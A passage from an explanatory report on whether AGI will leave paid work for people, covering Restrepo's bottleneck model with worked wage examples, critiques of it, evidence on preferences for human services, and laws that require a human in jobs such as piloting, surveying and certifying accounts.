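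Supplementary work can escape automation because its value does not keep rising. Suppose a portrait is worth $15 to buyers, and a computer-controlled machine could paint one with compute that would earn $25 elsewhere. The owner of the compute leaves portraits to painters, who earn $15 for each. If better software halves the compute needed, the machine's cost falls to $12.50 and painters have to match it. Being supplementary therefore does not guarantee that work is safe. Customer support is one of the listed examples of supplementary work, and Gates expects it to be among the first jobs displaced.

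Restrepo proves that machines take over all bottleneck work and that some supplementary work *may* stay with people. Nobody knows how much of today's employment is supplementary, or how much of that would be costly enough to automate that people would keep doing it. Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that "much of today's work" will survive. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the theory as a prediction that most human work will.

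### A worked example

A simple model economy shows where wages settle. It has 100 workers, each able to do either of two tasks. Its output is √(X1 × X2), where X1 and X2 are the amounts of each task done. Both tasks are bottlenecks, since output is zero if either is left undone.

Before AGI, 50 people do each task. Output is √(50 × 50) = 50, and the wage is 0.5.

Then AGI arrives, with α1 = 1 and α2 = 4. Task 2 takes machines four times as much compute as task 1, so people specialize in task 2, where each worker saves 4 units of compute and all 100 save 400. If the economy also has 1,000 units of compute, its total resources are equivalent to 1,400 units, and output is highest when half goes to each task. The 700 units for task 1 produce 700 units of it. The 700 for task 2 produce 700 ÷ 4 = 175 units, of which people do 100 and machines 75. Output is √(700 × 175) = 350.

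Once machines do both tasks, output in this economy is a quarter of its total resources. An extra unit of compute therefore adds 0.25 to output. An extra worker saves 4 units of compute and so adds 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is the wage in a competitive market. Employers would use compute instead if workers asked for more, and could profit by hiring workers who earned less, because that would free compute for other work.

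| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 350 | 1 | 28.6% |
| 100,000 | 25,100 | 1 | 0.4% |

Between 100 and 400 units of compute, machines do all of task 1 and people do all of task 2. In this range, more compute raises wages, because task 1 becomes plentiful and the economy needs more of what people do. Above 400, machines start doing task 2 as well, and the wage stops rising. Workers then earn twice as much as before AGI, but nearly all further growth goes to the owners of compute, and the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) approaches zero.

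The paper's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to this result. If half the workers had stopped working before AGI, output would have fallen by half. After AGI, with 100,000 units of compute, it would fall only from 25,100 to 25,050. Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute the income from compute through a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource like land, which would let people live well without a living wage.

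The wage also depends on software. If better software lowers α2 from 4 to 1, people no longer save more compute in task 2 than in task 1. An extra unit of compute now adds 0.5, an extra worker saves only one unit, and the wage returns to 0.5. At 100,000 units of compute, output nearly doubles to 50,050 while pay falls by half. As long as machines do both tasks, the wage in this example is

½ × √(α2/α1)

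so only the ratio between the two costs matters. Software that halves both leaves wages alone. People do well if some task remains much harder for machines than the rest, and badly if AI improves most at whatever it used to be worst at.

The labour share reaches zero only in the very long run, which is some way off by Restrepo's own figures. He cites estimates that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. (Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all brains combined.) Eight billion brains would then perform about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations per second, at least tens of thousands of times the current capacity of computers. The point at which the share reaches zero is probably closer than this comparison suggests, because software can do many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses.

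### Gradual and sudden transitions

In the table, the wage never falls, because machines can do both tasks from the start and only a shortage of compute limits their use. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition. With more tasks, a worker's pay can fall for a while as machines take over one of them, but the changes are gradual and people have time to move to other work.

He contrasts it with an algorithm-binding transition, in which compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a task. Suppose the small economy has 100,000 units of compute, but machines cannot do task 2 at all. Output is √(100,000 × 100), or about 3,162, and the wage is 15.8, since only people can do the scarce task. If someone then invents a system that does task 2 with α2 = 4, output rises to 25,100 and the wage falls at once to 1.

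Lichtenberg sees an early sign of such temporary premiums in American data-centre construction, where workers earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than on other building sites. The higher pay could equally come from an ordinary building boom, which would raise wages whether or not robots later did the work.

A law that reserved task 2 for people would prevent the fall in wages. The workers would together earn about 1,581 instead of 100, but output would stay at 3,162 instead of rising to 25,100. If a tax on compute funded a payment of 1,581 to the workers instead, more than 23,000 would be left for everyone else. In this example, reserving bottleneck work is an expensive way to protect incomes, although a worker might reasonably trust a reserved job more than a promised payment.

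Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also study the path of wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, machines become able to do increasingly complex tasks. Each newly automated task pushes workers into those that remain, which lowers wages. But machines and other capital also accumulate, which makes the remaining human work more productive. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which process is faster.

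Wages may rise forever if there are always enough highly complex tasks that machines cannot yet do, but they collapse if the complexity of human work has an upper limit and machines reach it. They may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment so much that there are too many workers for the remaining tasks. Scarce resources that nobody can reproduce can make the decline worse. Decades of rising wages would therefore be consistent with both lasting wage growth and an eventual collapse.

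In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse from a high level that scarcity had produced, as in the fall from 15.8 to 1. Whether wages can fall below their pre-AGI level depends on a further argument.

### Whether workers as a group must gain

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. He considers what would happen if some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way.

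In the small economy, ten workers in such a zone would produce 5, as they did before AGI. If the wage outside were 0.4, the rest of the economy would lose 4 when they left, so total output would rise by 1. In a competitive economy, such a gain would not go unused, so the wage outside cannot stay below 0.5.

The proof covers only total wages, so people with skills that used to be rare may still lose a great deal. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AGI would need land, metals and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails for wages alone. It still holds for wages combined with income from land and other scarce resources, but a worker who rents her home and owns none of these resources could still be worse off. However, Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of energy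 and usable land.

In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that he starts his comparison from the wrong point. Today's economy is already partly automated, and the step from there to full automation could hurt workers even if they end up better off than with no automation. The algorithm-binding example supports their objection, because a worker's pay falls from 15.8 to 1, even though that is still twice the wage in the economy without machines.

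David Autor and Neil Thompson found that wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass gives the example of satellite navigation, which let people without a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets compete for the same passengers. There are now more drivers, and their work needs less expertise. An occupation can therefore gain jobs while its pay falls.

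Thompson and colleagues also raise a political worry in their reply. The model assumes that everyone earns exactly what they add to output. If the owners of AI became overwhelmingly rich, they might have the power to change this, and workers might depend on transfers they have little influence over.

### Other objections to the model

The model also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all work doubles output. "Output" here covers both what the economy produces and how much people value it. Thompson and colleagues point out that when people become twice as rich, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment rather than wanting twice as much of everything. They also have enough of some things, and want others, such as the best house in the street, because not everyone can have them.

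Under this objection, tasks can move between the two categories as people get richer. If people want ever more live theatre, its value keeps rising, and it may become worth automating or, if machines cannot replace the actors, may pay them growing wages. If people eventually have all the food they want, growing food stops being a bottleneck. The objection therefore makes it harder to predict which jobs would remain, but it does not show whether there would be more or fewer of them.

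Scarce materials, such as rare earth minerals, could also limit growth however much compute there is. For the model's results to hold, AI would have to find substitutes for these materials as well as for labour. If it could not, output would grow more slowly, and some of the income that goes to owners of compute in the model would go to mine owners instead. Workers would not necessarily gain from this.

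Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace people in every kind of work. Spectators watch athletes because they are human, so a faster machine would not serve the same purpose. Restrepo thinks that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if a system matched the best therapists in the world, knew its patients perfectly and was always available. His view is arguable for therapy, but it does not work for a footrace.

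His critics add that this does not matter much for growth. If the economy can keep growing without more footraces, then AI that can do enough tasks would produce most of the same results as AI that can do all of them. They therefore suggest a weaker definition of AGI, which requires only enough automation for output to grow without limit. Human athletes could keep their work, and perhaps good wages, even though growth would hardly depend on them. The model also leaves out that people may want work for its own sake as they become richer and look for something creative to do. This could keep them working, but it would not give anyone a reason to pay them.

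### How much computing automation would need

The model assumes that compute will grow. Thompson and colleagues think this obscures the most important question for the next few decades, which is how fast it will grow, since slow growth would leave people doing work that AI could do in principle.

Growth in computing power may slow. The annual improvement in ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–18, and the components on chips are approaching the size of atoms. The graphics chips used for AI have improved for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and without progress in either algorithms or hardware,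 more computing would cost proportionally more.

AI has since overtaken the average person on ARC-AGI-2, their example of a task with very high computing needs. The test measures whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar visual puzzles. In 2025 the best AI scored 16 percent, against an average of 62 percent for people, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. They thought it could take many orders of magnitude more compute to overtake people. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4 percent in July 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous winner.

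The cost also fell. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports a score above 90 percent at negligible cost per task. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that reached 87.22 percent by running an open-source model for twelve hours on four graphics chips. The system combined many improvements in design and training, with no single breakthrough. In the model's terms, α fell sharply within about a year.

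Costs are high again on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organization had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. For now, people are a much cheaper way to solve these games, but that will not last long if AI costs fall as they did on ARC-AGI-2.

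Someone also has to pay for the compute. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can finance itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continued automation needs an investment of 20 a year. Workers earn 100 and save 10 percent of it, and the owners of machines earn 30 and save 40 percent. Together they save 22, which is enough, but the owners' share is only 12. If automation cuts wages before the owners' income has grown, it reduces the savings that fund it. Once the owners earn 50, they save 20 and can fund automation without the workers. Edhan and Hellman call this point breakaway.

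So automation can slow itself down, but only before breakaway. After that, wages may rise or fall, depending on how easily machines substitute for people. In the model, a job stays human as long as at least one essential task in it requires a person. Near full automation, the number of such jobs can shrink while their average pay holds steady or rises, so high pay in the remaining human jobs would be poor evidence that there is enough work for everyone.

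### Physical work and limited compute

Physical tasks may stay expensive to automate. Perception and movement come easily to people but often take far more computing than mathematics or logic, which people find hard. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates that real-time physical tasks need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and builds a large computing gap between physical and cognitive tasks into the model.

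If compute stops growing, or if machines can never do some essential physical task, people keep a positive share of income. In the small economy, if task 2 is physical and compute stops at 300 units, using machines for task 2 never becomes worthwhile, and workers keep half of all income, with a wage of about 0.87. If compute keeps growing and the physical task merely takes a lot of it, people keep a positive share for longer but not forever. α already differed from task to task in the original model, although Bara presents unequal compute requirements as a departure from it. Bara does add the possibility that α stays infinite or that compute has a ceiling.

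In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates deserve little weight because the example treats 10²² operations as the world's capacity per year. Such figures normally give capacity per second, so the example understates compute by a factor of about 30 million. It also includes only about half a million full-time workers. With a billion physical workers and capacity counted per second, the same calculation gives about 44 years for physical work if compute grows 22 percent a year, and under 13 if it doubles every year. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms, which would shorten these times, and the cost of building the robots, which would lengthen them.

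Limited compute is therefore a good reason to expect physical occupations to outlast office work, but it gives little reason to expect them to last indefinitely. People would have a permanent role only if there were an essential task that machines could never do at any price, and nobody has shown that any physical task meets that condition.

### Why partial automation may be cheaper

Employers also have to decide how much of a task to automate. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of tasks that computer vision can already do, such as inspecting products. Svanberg's team estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

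This cannot be true of most such tasks. A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. For people still to be cheaper in twenty years, the machine would have to cost about a million times as much as the workers now. That is possible where a small firm would need a custom system to replace a few minutes of someone's day, but not where many workers do the same inspection. General-purpose AI weakens the argument further, because many customers share the cost of developing one model.

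*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), by Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming and others at MIT, makes a stronger argument that does not depend on today's prices. Accuracy becomes more expensive the closer it gets to perfection. An AI system that handles most of a task well may be cheap, while one that handles all of it can cost orders of magnitude more. The cheapest arrangement is therefore often to have AI do the easy part and a person do the rest. The paper concludes that this arrangement is frequently permanent rather than a stage on the way to full automation.

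An invented cost curve shows how this works. Suppose a person can do a batch of work for $100, and an AI system that leaves a fraction r of it to her costs $2/r. The total cost is

100r + 2/r

and it is lowest when r is about 0.14. The AI then costs about $14 and the person another $14, so the employer pays $28 instead of $100. To bring r down to 0.001, the employer would have to spend $2,000 on AI in order to save a few dollars of wages.

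The MIT researchers applied their approach to computer vision and found that less than 4 percent of US labour compensation was attractive to automate in this way, according to Krass. The share is small partly because most pay is for tasks that have little to do with recognizing images, so it doesn't show how much AI as a whole could take over. Fleming thinks full automation will be limited to relatively few tasks, with partial automation common everywhere else.

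But partial automation can be permanent and still leave people with very little to do. If the price of computing in the example falls a hundredfold, total cost is lowest at r = 0.014. The employer still needs a person, and may always need one, but for about a seventieth of the original work. Employment would stay at its old level only if customers bought about seventy times as much of the service.

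## The argument that people will want or require humans

Susskind explains why people might want or require a human by separating the outcome of a task from the process that produces it. A patient who cares only about the outcome, a correct diagnosis, has no reason to refuse a machine that is right more often than her doctor. Someone who buys a hand-knitted jumper also values the process, so an identical jumper knitted by a machine would not be what she wanted.

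People may prefer that a human do a task, or they may believe that a human ought to do it. Susskind calls these barriers to automation preference limits and moral limits. He thinks both could leave paid work for people even if machines did every task more productively.

### Preference limits

Some preferences for human work are aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it, and people buy hand-brewed coffee and tailored suits out of a similar preference.

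Other reasons for wanting humans have to do with achievement, and chess is the main example. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who wondered whether audiences and sponsors would lose interest in human players. He put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and for a time such teams could beat a computer playing alone. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, after a day of practice against itself, played a hundred games against the best existing chess program without losing one, and it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. Chess between humans flourished anyway. At the end of 2022 the New York Times reported that the game had not been so popular since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972. Spectators like to see how far a human mind can go, even though machines play better.

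Chess is better evidence about audiences than about employment, because millions can watch the same few players and most people who play do it for fun. It also provides little evidence about work whose result the customer needs, such as a pharmacist counting pills.

Susskind is warier of claims about empathy, such as professionals' frequent claim that clients need the personal touch. Shoppers accepted automatic checkouts and taxpayers accepted tax software, though neither imitates a friendly cashier or accountant, because they wanted the outcome. He thinks machines can often understand what a person feels better than people can, but he sees no progress at all towards machines that share the feeling. Empathy therefore protects only work in which the customer wants someone to share the feeling. A dying patient, for example, may want a person who knows what suffering is as well as good pain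 relief.

PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which participants read excerpts from real therapy sessions and matching ones written by a version of ChatGPT. They rated the AI's text higher for empathy until they learned that a machine had written it. The words were the same, so the participants must have cared about their source. But they were judging transcripts, and a person in distress in the middle of the night might care less.

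### Moral limits

Many people believe that a human should decide whether to fire a weapon, how long to send someone to prison, or when to stop treating a dying patient. They can believe this without thinking that a human would decide better. Their reasons differ, and each reason applies more to some of these decisions than to others.

One reason for requiring a human, which goes back to Kant, is that moral judgement belongs to rational beings and a machine can only copy it. This would apply to all three decisions. Another is accountability. If a weapon kills the wrong people, a court can punish the officer who ordered the strike, but punishing software makes no sense. The philosopher John Tasioulas gives a third reason, solidarity. A human judge and the defendant share a rational nature, which the judge exercises in considering what the defendant did. This applies most naturally to sentencing.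 In end-of-life care, the moral case for a human decision overlaps with the patient's wish for human company, and the two are often hard to tell apart.

These reasons would preserve different amounts of work. Accountability requires only that someone answer for each decision, so one official could answer for hundreds of machine-prepared decisions a day. Solidarity would preserve more work, because a judge would have to spend time thinking about each defendant.

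Some defenders of human decisions also argue that people can explain themselves better than machines can. Susskind thinks this argument is weak because it is a claim about outcomes. Doctors cannot fully explain their diagnoses either, and an AI system may eventually explain itself more clearly than they do.

### Which jobs people say they would keep human

In their October 2025 working paper *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections on principle. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated ten occupations twice, first based on what AI can do now and then imagining AI that outperformed people at much lower cost.

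With current AI, a majority supported automating 30 percent of the occupations, a share that rose to 58 percent with the better and cheaper AI. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance.

Friis and Riley used seven statements to measure objections on principle. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) quote one of them in *Morally Repugnant AI?*: "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." An occupation counted as morally protected if its average score was clearly above 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. About 12 percent of occupations met this test. For roughly another 30 percent, most people would not hand the job over even to a superior machine but did not clearly find the idea repugnant.

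*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives the scores at both ends of the scale.

| Occupation | Closest of Susskind's reasons | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy | Empathy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | Empathy | 5.86 |
| Couples and family therapists | Empathy | 5.64 |
| Judges in administrative cases | Moral judgement | 5.62 |
| Athletes | Achievement | 5.52 |
| Switchboard operators | None | 2.52 |
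| File clerks | None | 2.17 |

The top five match his categories rather well.

The 12 percent figure is rough because each occupation had only about 25 raters. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 (an assumed value), the margin of error would be about 0.6, and an occupation would have needed an average near 4.6 to count as protected. A larger survey would probably find more protected occupations and more that people would clearly give up to AI. The figure is a share of occupations, not of workers.

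People may also accept AI in parts of a job that they want to keep human. Downes and her colleagues asked academics and communications professionals how they used AI, and found that they were willing to use it for some tasks but not others. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because then the lecture would not be her contribution. A priest could likewise leave the parish accounts to software without upsetting anyone.

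People who object to AI on principle mostly expect to keep objecting. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers four applications of AI, most participants did not oppose its use, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. However, people do not always predict accurately whether they will change their minds.

### What people choose and pay for

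Surveys about what ought to happen cost the respondent nothing. Experiments that make people choose between services come closer to real demand.

Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, offered 1,989 Americans hypothetical AI services for five purposes. Interest was highest for practical uses and lowest for romance. Making the services free raised interest sharply, but less for purposes such as friendship. So a machine's lower price may matter less in personal services than in office work.

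*Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China* reports a similar experiment with 1,034 members of the public. Respondents chose between types of consultation for chronic disease, acute illness, cancer and sexually transmitted infections. They liked seeing a doctor in person best, followed by chatbot advice that a clinician had reviewed, and they disliked chatbots on their own. This may show a taste for human doctors, or only a belief that doctors make fewer mistakes. If the second is true, the preference will fade as chatbots improve.

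Some evidence comes from an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints, which the economist Alex Imas ran with Graelin Mandel and describes in *What will be scarce?*. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21 percent. Bidders seem to have felt that a machine could always make another. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) report in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that, in the same research, even slight AI involvement lowered a work's value disproportionately. An artist who lets AI do a small part of the work may therefore lose much of the premium for human-made art, and an artist who uses no AI needs some way to prove it.

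Art is an easy case for this argument. For most services, nobody has measured how much extra customers would pay to keep a human in the one task that matters to them, as Imas acknowledged in an interview with Patel. He gave the example of a doctor who still gives patients the news and supports them after AI has taken over the paperwork, phone calls and diagnoses. Whether the remaining work would support a job depends on how much patients would pay for it.

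### Whether richer societies buy more human services

Imas argues that such demand will grow as AI makes people richer. About 40 percent of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much of it, they spent the savings on other things, increasingly services. He cites Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than to changes in relative prices.

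If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, he expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. As an invented example, suppose people spend a fifth of their income on such services, and this spending rises by 1.5 percent for every 1 percent rise in income. If everyone's income doubled, this spending would grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and its share of income would rise from 20 to 28 percent. American households already show this pattern. In 2022 the richest fifth spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

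Imas also thinks that people's desire for things others cannot have is never satisfied for long. His most everyday example is Starbucks, which had the machines to replace many baristas, tried running its cafés with fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring again. The example is ambiguous because the chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups but also ceramic cups and better seats, which a café can have without extra staff.

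The most thorough reply comes from the economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing how strong the case for human services could be. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services, and suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

This person can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machines and at most 1 from people, so they care little about human services. But the supply of people is limited. If the quantity of human services, L, stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each good is worth to the buyer, human services take 9 percent of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods, K, is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The share rises because once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, more of them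 are worth almost nothing, so spending shifts to human services such as singing and massage.

Trammell does not expect this to happen, because the formula holds the range of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share they spend on singers is still close to zero. Suppose new inventions raise the ceiling on what machines can provide from 10 to N, so that satisfaction becomes

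N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If N rises in step with K, the share of spending that goes to human services falls from 50 percent when K is 1 to 9 percent when K is 10 and 1 percent when K is 100. This result depends on whether inventors can keep creating things people want, which AI would presumably help them do.

This also weakens the evidence from household budgets. Rich people today spend more on human services than poor people choosing from the same range of goods, but that does not show what everyone will buy in fifty years, when there will be new things to spend money on. Imas replies that he predicts only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that the labour share will be high. The two positions are closer than they first appear, though how close depends on how large a share of the economy "substantial" means.

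Trammell's other objection is that watching a human performer takes time people could spend on something else, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, they may decline the human version even when it is free. He notes that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver.

### Whether the preference would survive better machines

Restrepo extends his argument about therapists to medicine, asking whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Hardly any would, since they want the child to recover, which suggests that people would accept diagnosis by AI. But those parents might still pay for a nurse to sit by the bed, so the example gives little reason to think people would stop wanting comfort from humans.

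Susskind has doubts about his own preference limits. A large enough improvement in outcomes should persuade most people to give up a human process. Tastes can also change, and people may come to admire music precisely because no single human could have written it. In medicine, there are signs that attitudes are changing. Medical Economics (2026) reports a survey of nearly 9,000 healthcare consumers in the United States, Germany and China, which found that patients trust generative AI nearly as much as their own doctors. Patients who trust AI may still prefer a doctor, but they have one less reason to insist on one.

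Moral limits are firmer only if they don't depend on outcomes. If human judges convict 20 innocent people in every 1,000 defendants and an AI judge convicts 1, someone who wants human judges because she thinks they are fairer should change her mind. Someone who believes that only a human may judge another can consistently refuse, but has to accept 19 more wrongful convictions. Susskind thinks this view could withstand any improvement in machines, though he expects that even its firmest adherents would find it hard to maintain.

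Experiments can measure how many people would keep refusing AI as it improved. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) designed one with about 1,500 Americans to find out how much better an AI judge or autonomous weapon would have to be before they accepted it. Friis and Riley's question specified only that the AI was better and much cheaper, so it cannot distinguish people who would never accept an AI judge from those who would want very strong evidence first.

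### How many jobs, and for whom

Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality, therapy and similar services, almost a third of all employment. This figure is better read as an upper limit on today's relational work, because it includes hotel cleaners and kitchen staff whom guests never see, and because teachers and nurses spend much of their week on tasks that nobody needs a human to do.

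Counting only the arts, entertainment and recreation, where the case for human work is clearest, gives a much lower figure. Trammell puts wages there at under 0.6 percent of American GDP, which is at most 1 percent of all pay if workers receive about 60 percent of national income. The plausible range is therefore very wide, and the answer depends mostly on whether people will want or require humans in care and teaching.

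Customers' time also limits how many people can work in jobs that provide individual attention. If half the population worked 36 hours a week in such jobs, people of all ages would have to receive an average of 18 hours of attention a week. Toddlers and frail people could conceivably receive that much, but it would be a lot for a busy adult. The limit doesn't apply to tailors and cooks, because the customer need not be present while they work.

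The money would not be spread evenly either. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people want to protect tend to pay more than others and employ disproportionately many white and female workers. But McGurk and Khachaturov point out that women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of the care work, and may not receive the premium that customers pay for it. If many displaced office workers moved into care, competition would push pay down further. In the arts, a few stars could take most of the income. McGurk and Khachaturov accept that verified human work may pay well per piece and still provide a living for few people.

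Customers also need income to pay for services performed by people. If most income goes to the owners of machines, demand for these services will depend on what those owners choose to buy, or on governments redistributing enough for others to buy them too. Imas limits his argument to rich countries and worries more about poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods.

Moral objections create jobs less directly than preferences do. Someone who believes that therapists should be human can pay for a human therapist, but she cannot stop her neighbours from using a chatbot unless the law forbids it.

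## Existing laws that require a human

A law can keep a person in a job even when customers would be happy to do without them. American airlines must put two pilots in every cockpit, so passengers who trust the autopilot still pay for both. This weakens Gates's argument that competition will make companies remove people once AI is reliable, because no airline can undercut its rivals by flying without pilots if that is illegal for all of them.

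In *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) makes the broader argument that legal rules will limit how far AI changes the economy more than any lack of intelligence will. He was responding to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had imagined everyone having a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart asks what good that would be when a human lawyer has to file the motion.

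Better AI would not change these rules by itself. Each state legislature would have to amend its law before a machine could practise medicine in that state. Legislators wrote most such rules for reasons unrelated to AI, such as keeping incompetent surgeons away from patients or having someone to prosecute when a company's accounts are false, and they assumed that a person would do the work.

Rinehart also cites research that found lawyers' advantage comes from knowing procedures and institutions rather than abstract law. This point is weaker, because software can also learn a court's procedures.

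### Five kinds of requirement

Rinehart distinguishes five things a rule can specify. The rules differ a good deal in how much they leave for a person to do.

| What the rule fixes | Example | Least that a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Surveying licences in North Carolina | Take charge of the survey |
| Who must be present | Two-person crews on American freight trains | Be part of the crew on board |
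| Who decides | Medical diagnosis in New York | Make the diagnosis, or adopt the machine's |
| Who controls the machine | Two pilots on American airliners | Sit at the controls, ready to take over |
| Who bears responsibility | Certified accounts of American public companies | Review, sign and face the penalty |

A rule the Federal Railroad Administration adopted in 2024 requires at least two crew members on most trains. It makes exceptions for some small railroads and some existing one-person operations, and a railroad can apply for permission to run other trains with one person. Rinehart notes that European countries already use one-person crews, so technology alone does not determine the American number. Rules that require workers to be present can also tie their number to the size of the service. An American airliner with more than 100 seats must carry two flight attendants, plus one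 for every 50 seats, or part of 50, above 100. A plane with 180 seats therefore needs four, regardless of how much of the cabin service machines could do.

As an example of a rule about who decides, Rinehart gives the requirement that a doctor make the final diagnosis, even if an AI system has summarized all the evidence. In New York this follows from the licensing law, which defines medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human disease or injury and reserves it for people with a licence or other legal authority. But in 2018 the Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The result only indicates whether the clinic should send the patient to an eye specialist, who still decides on any treatment.

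A law that requires a human may leave that person little to do when nothing goes wrong. Software does much of the flying on airliners, but U.S. federal rules require at least two pilots and give the pilot in command final authority over the flight. The rules already allow an approved autopilot to replace the second pilot on some charter planes with fewer than ten passenger seats.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Even if software prepared every figure, the law would require only those two officers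 to sign, however many accountants the company employed.

Rinehart's other example of responsibility is that a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities, must supervise its trading algorithms. Here the law effectively requires automation as well as people. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a firm with direct access to an exchange to block orders above preset limits before they reach it, which only software can do fast enough. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

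The five kinds overlap. An airline pilot must hold a licence, be on board, make the final decisions and answer for the flight. An airline wanting to fly passengers without a pilot would need changes to all of those rules, not just the one on crew size.

### How a licence excludes a machine

Rinehart calls licences the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for one. A licensing law defines an activity, lists the personal qualifications for a licence, and penalises anyone who does the activity without one. Judge Wynn (2024), in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, sets out these provisions for land surveying in North Carolina.

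The state defines surveying broadly, so surveying work done with a new instrument still falls under the definition. It covers mapping and interpreting "reliable scientific measurements" of the land and anything built on it, and it lists aerial photography among the ways of collecting them. It also covers creating or modifying computerized data as part of surveying.

The qualifications for surveyors are written with a human career in mind. An applicant must be of good character, provide five references, and submit examples of surveying work that she did or supervised herself. The board may interview her. If she has a high school diploma but no degree in surveying, she needs either nine years of increasingly responsible experience under a practising surveyor or seven years and an apprenticeship, and must pass at least two examinations. Although an AI system might well pass the examinations,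 it has no character for references to vouch for, and the law provides no way to count its training as years spent under a surveyor.

Anyone who practises without a licence risks civil penalties and a misdemeanour charge. Courts cannot jail a program, so when one makes maps, the penalty in practice falls on the person or firm that sells them.

### The drone mapping case

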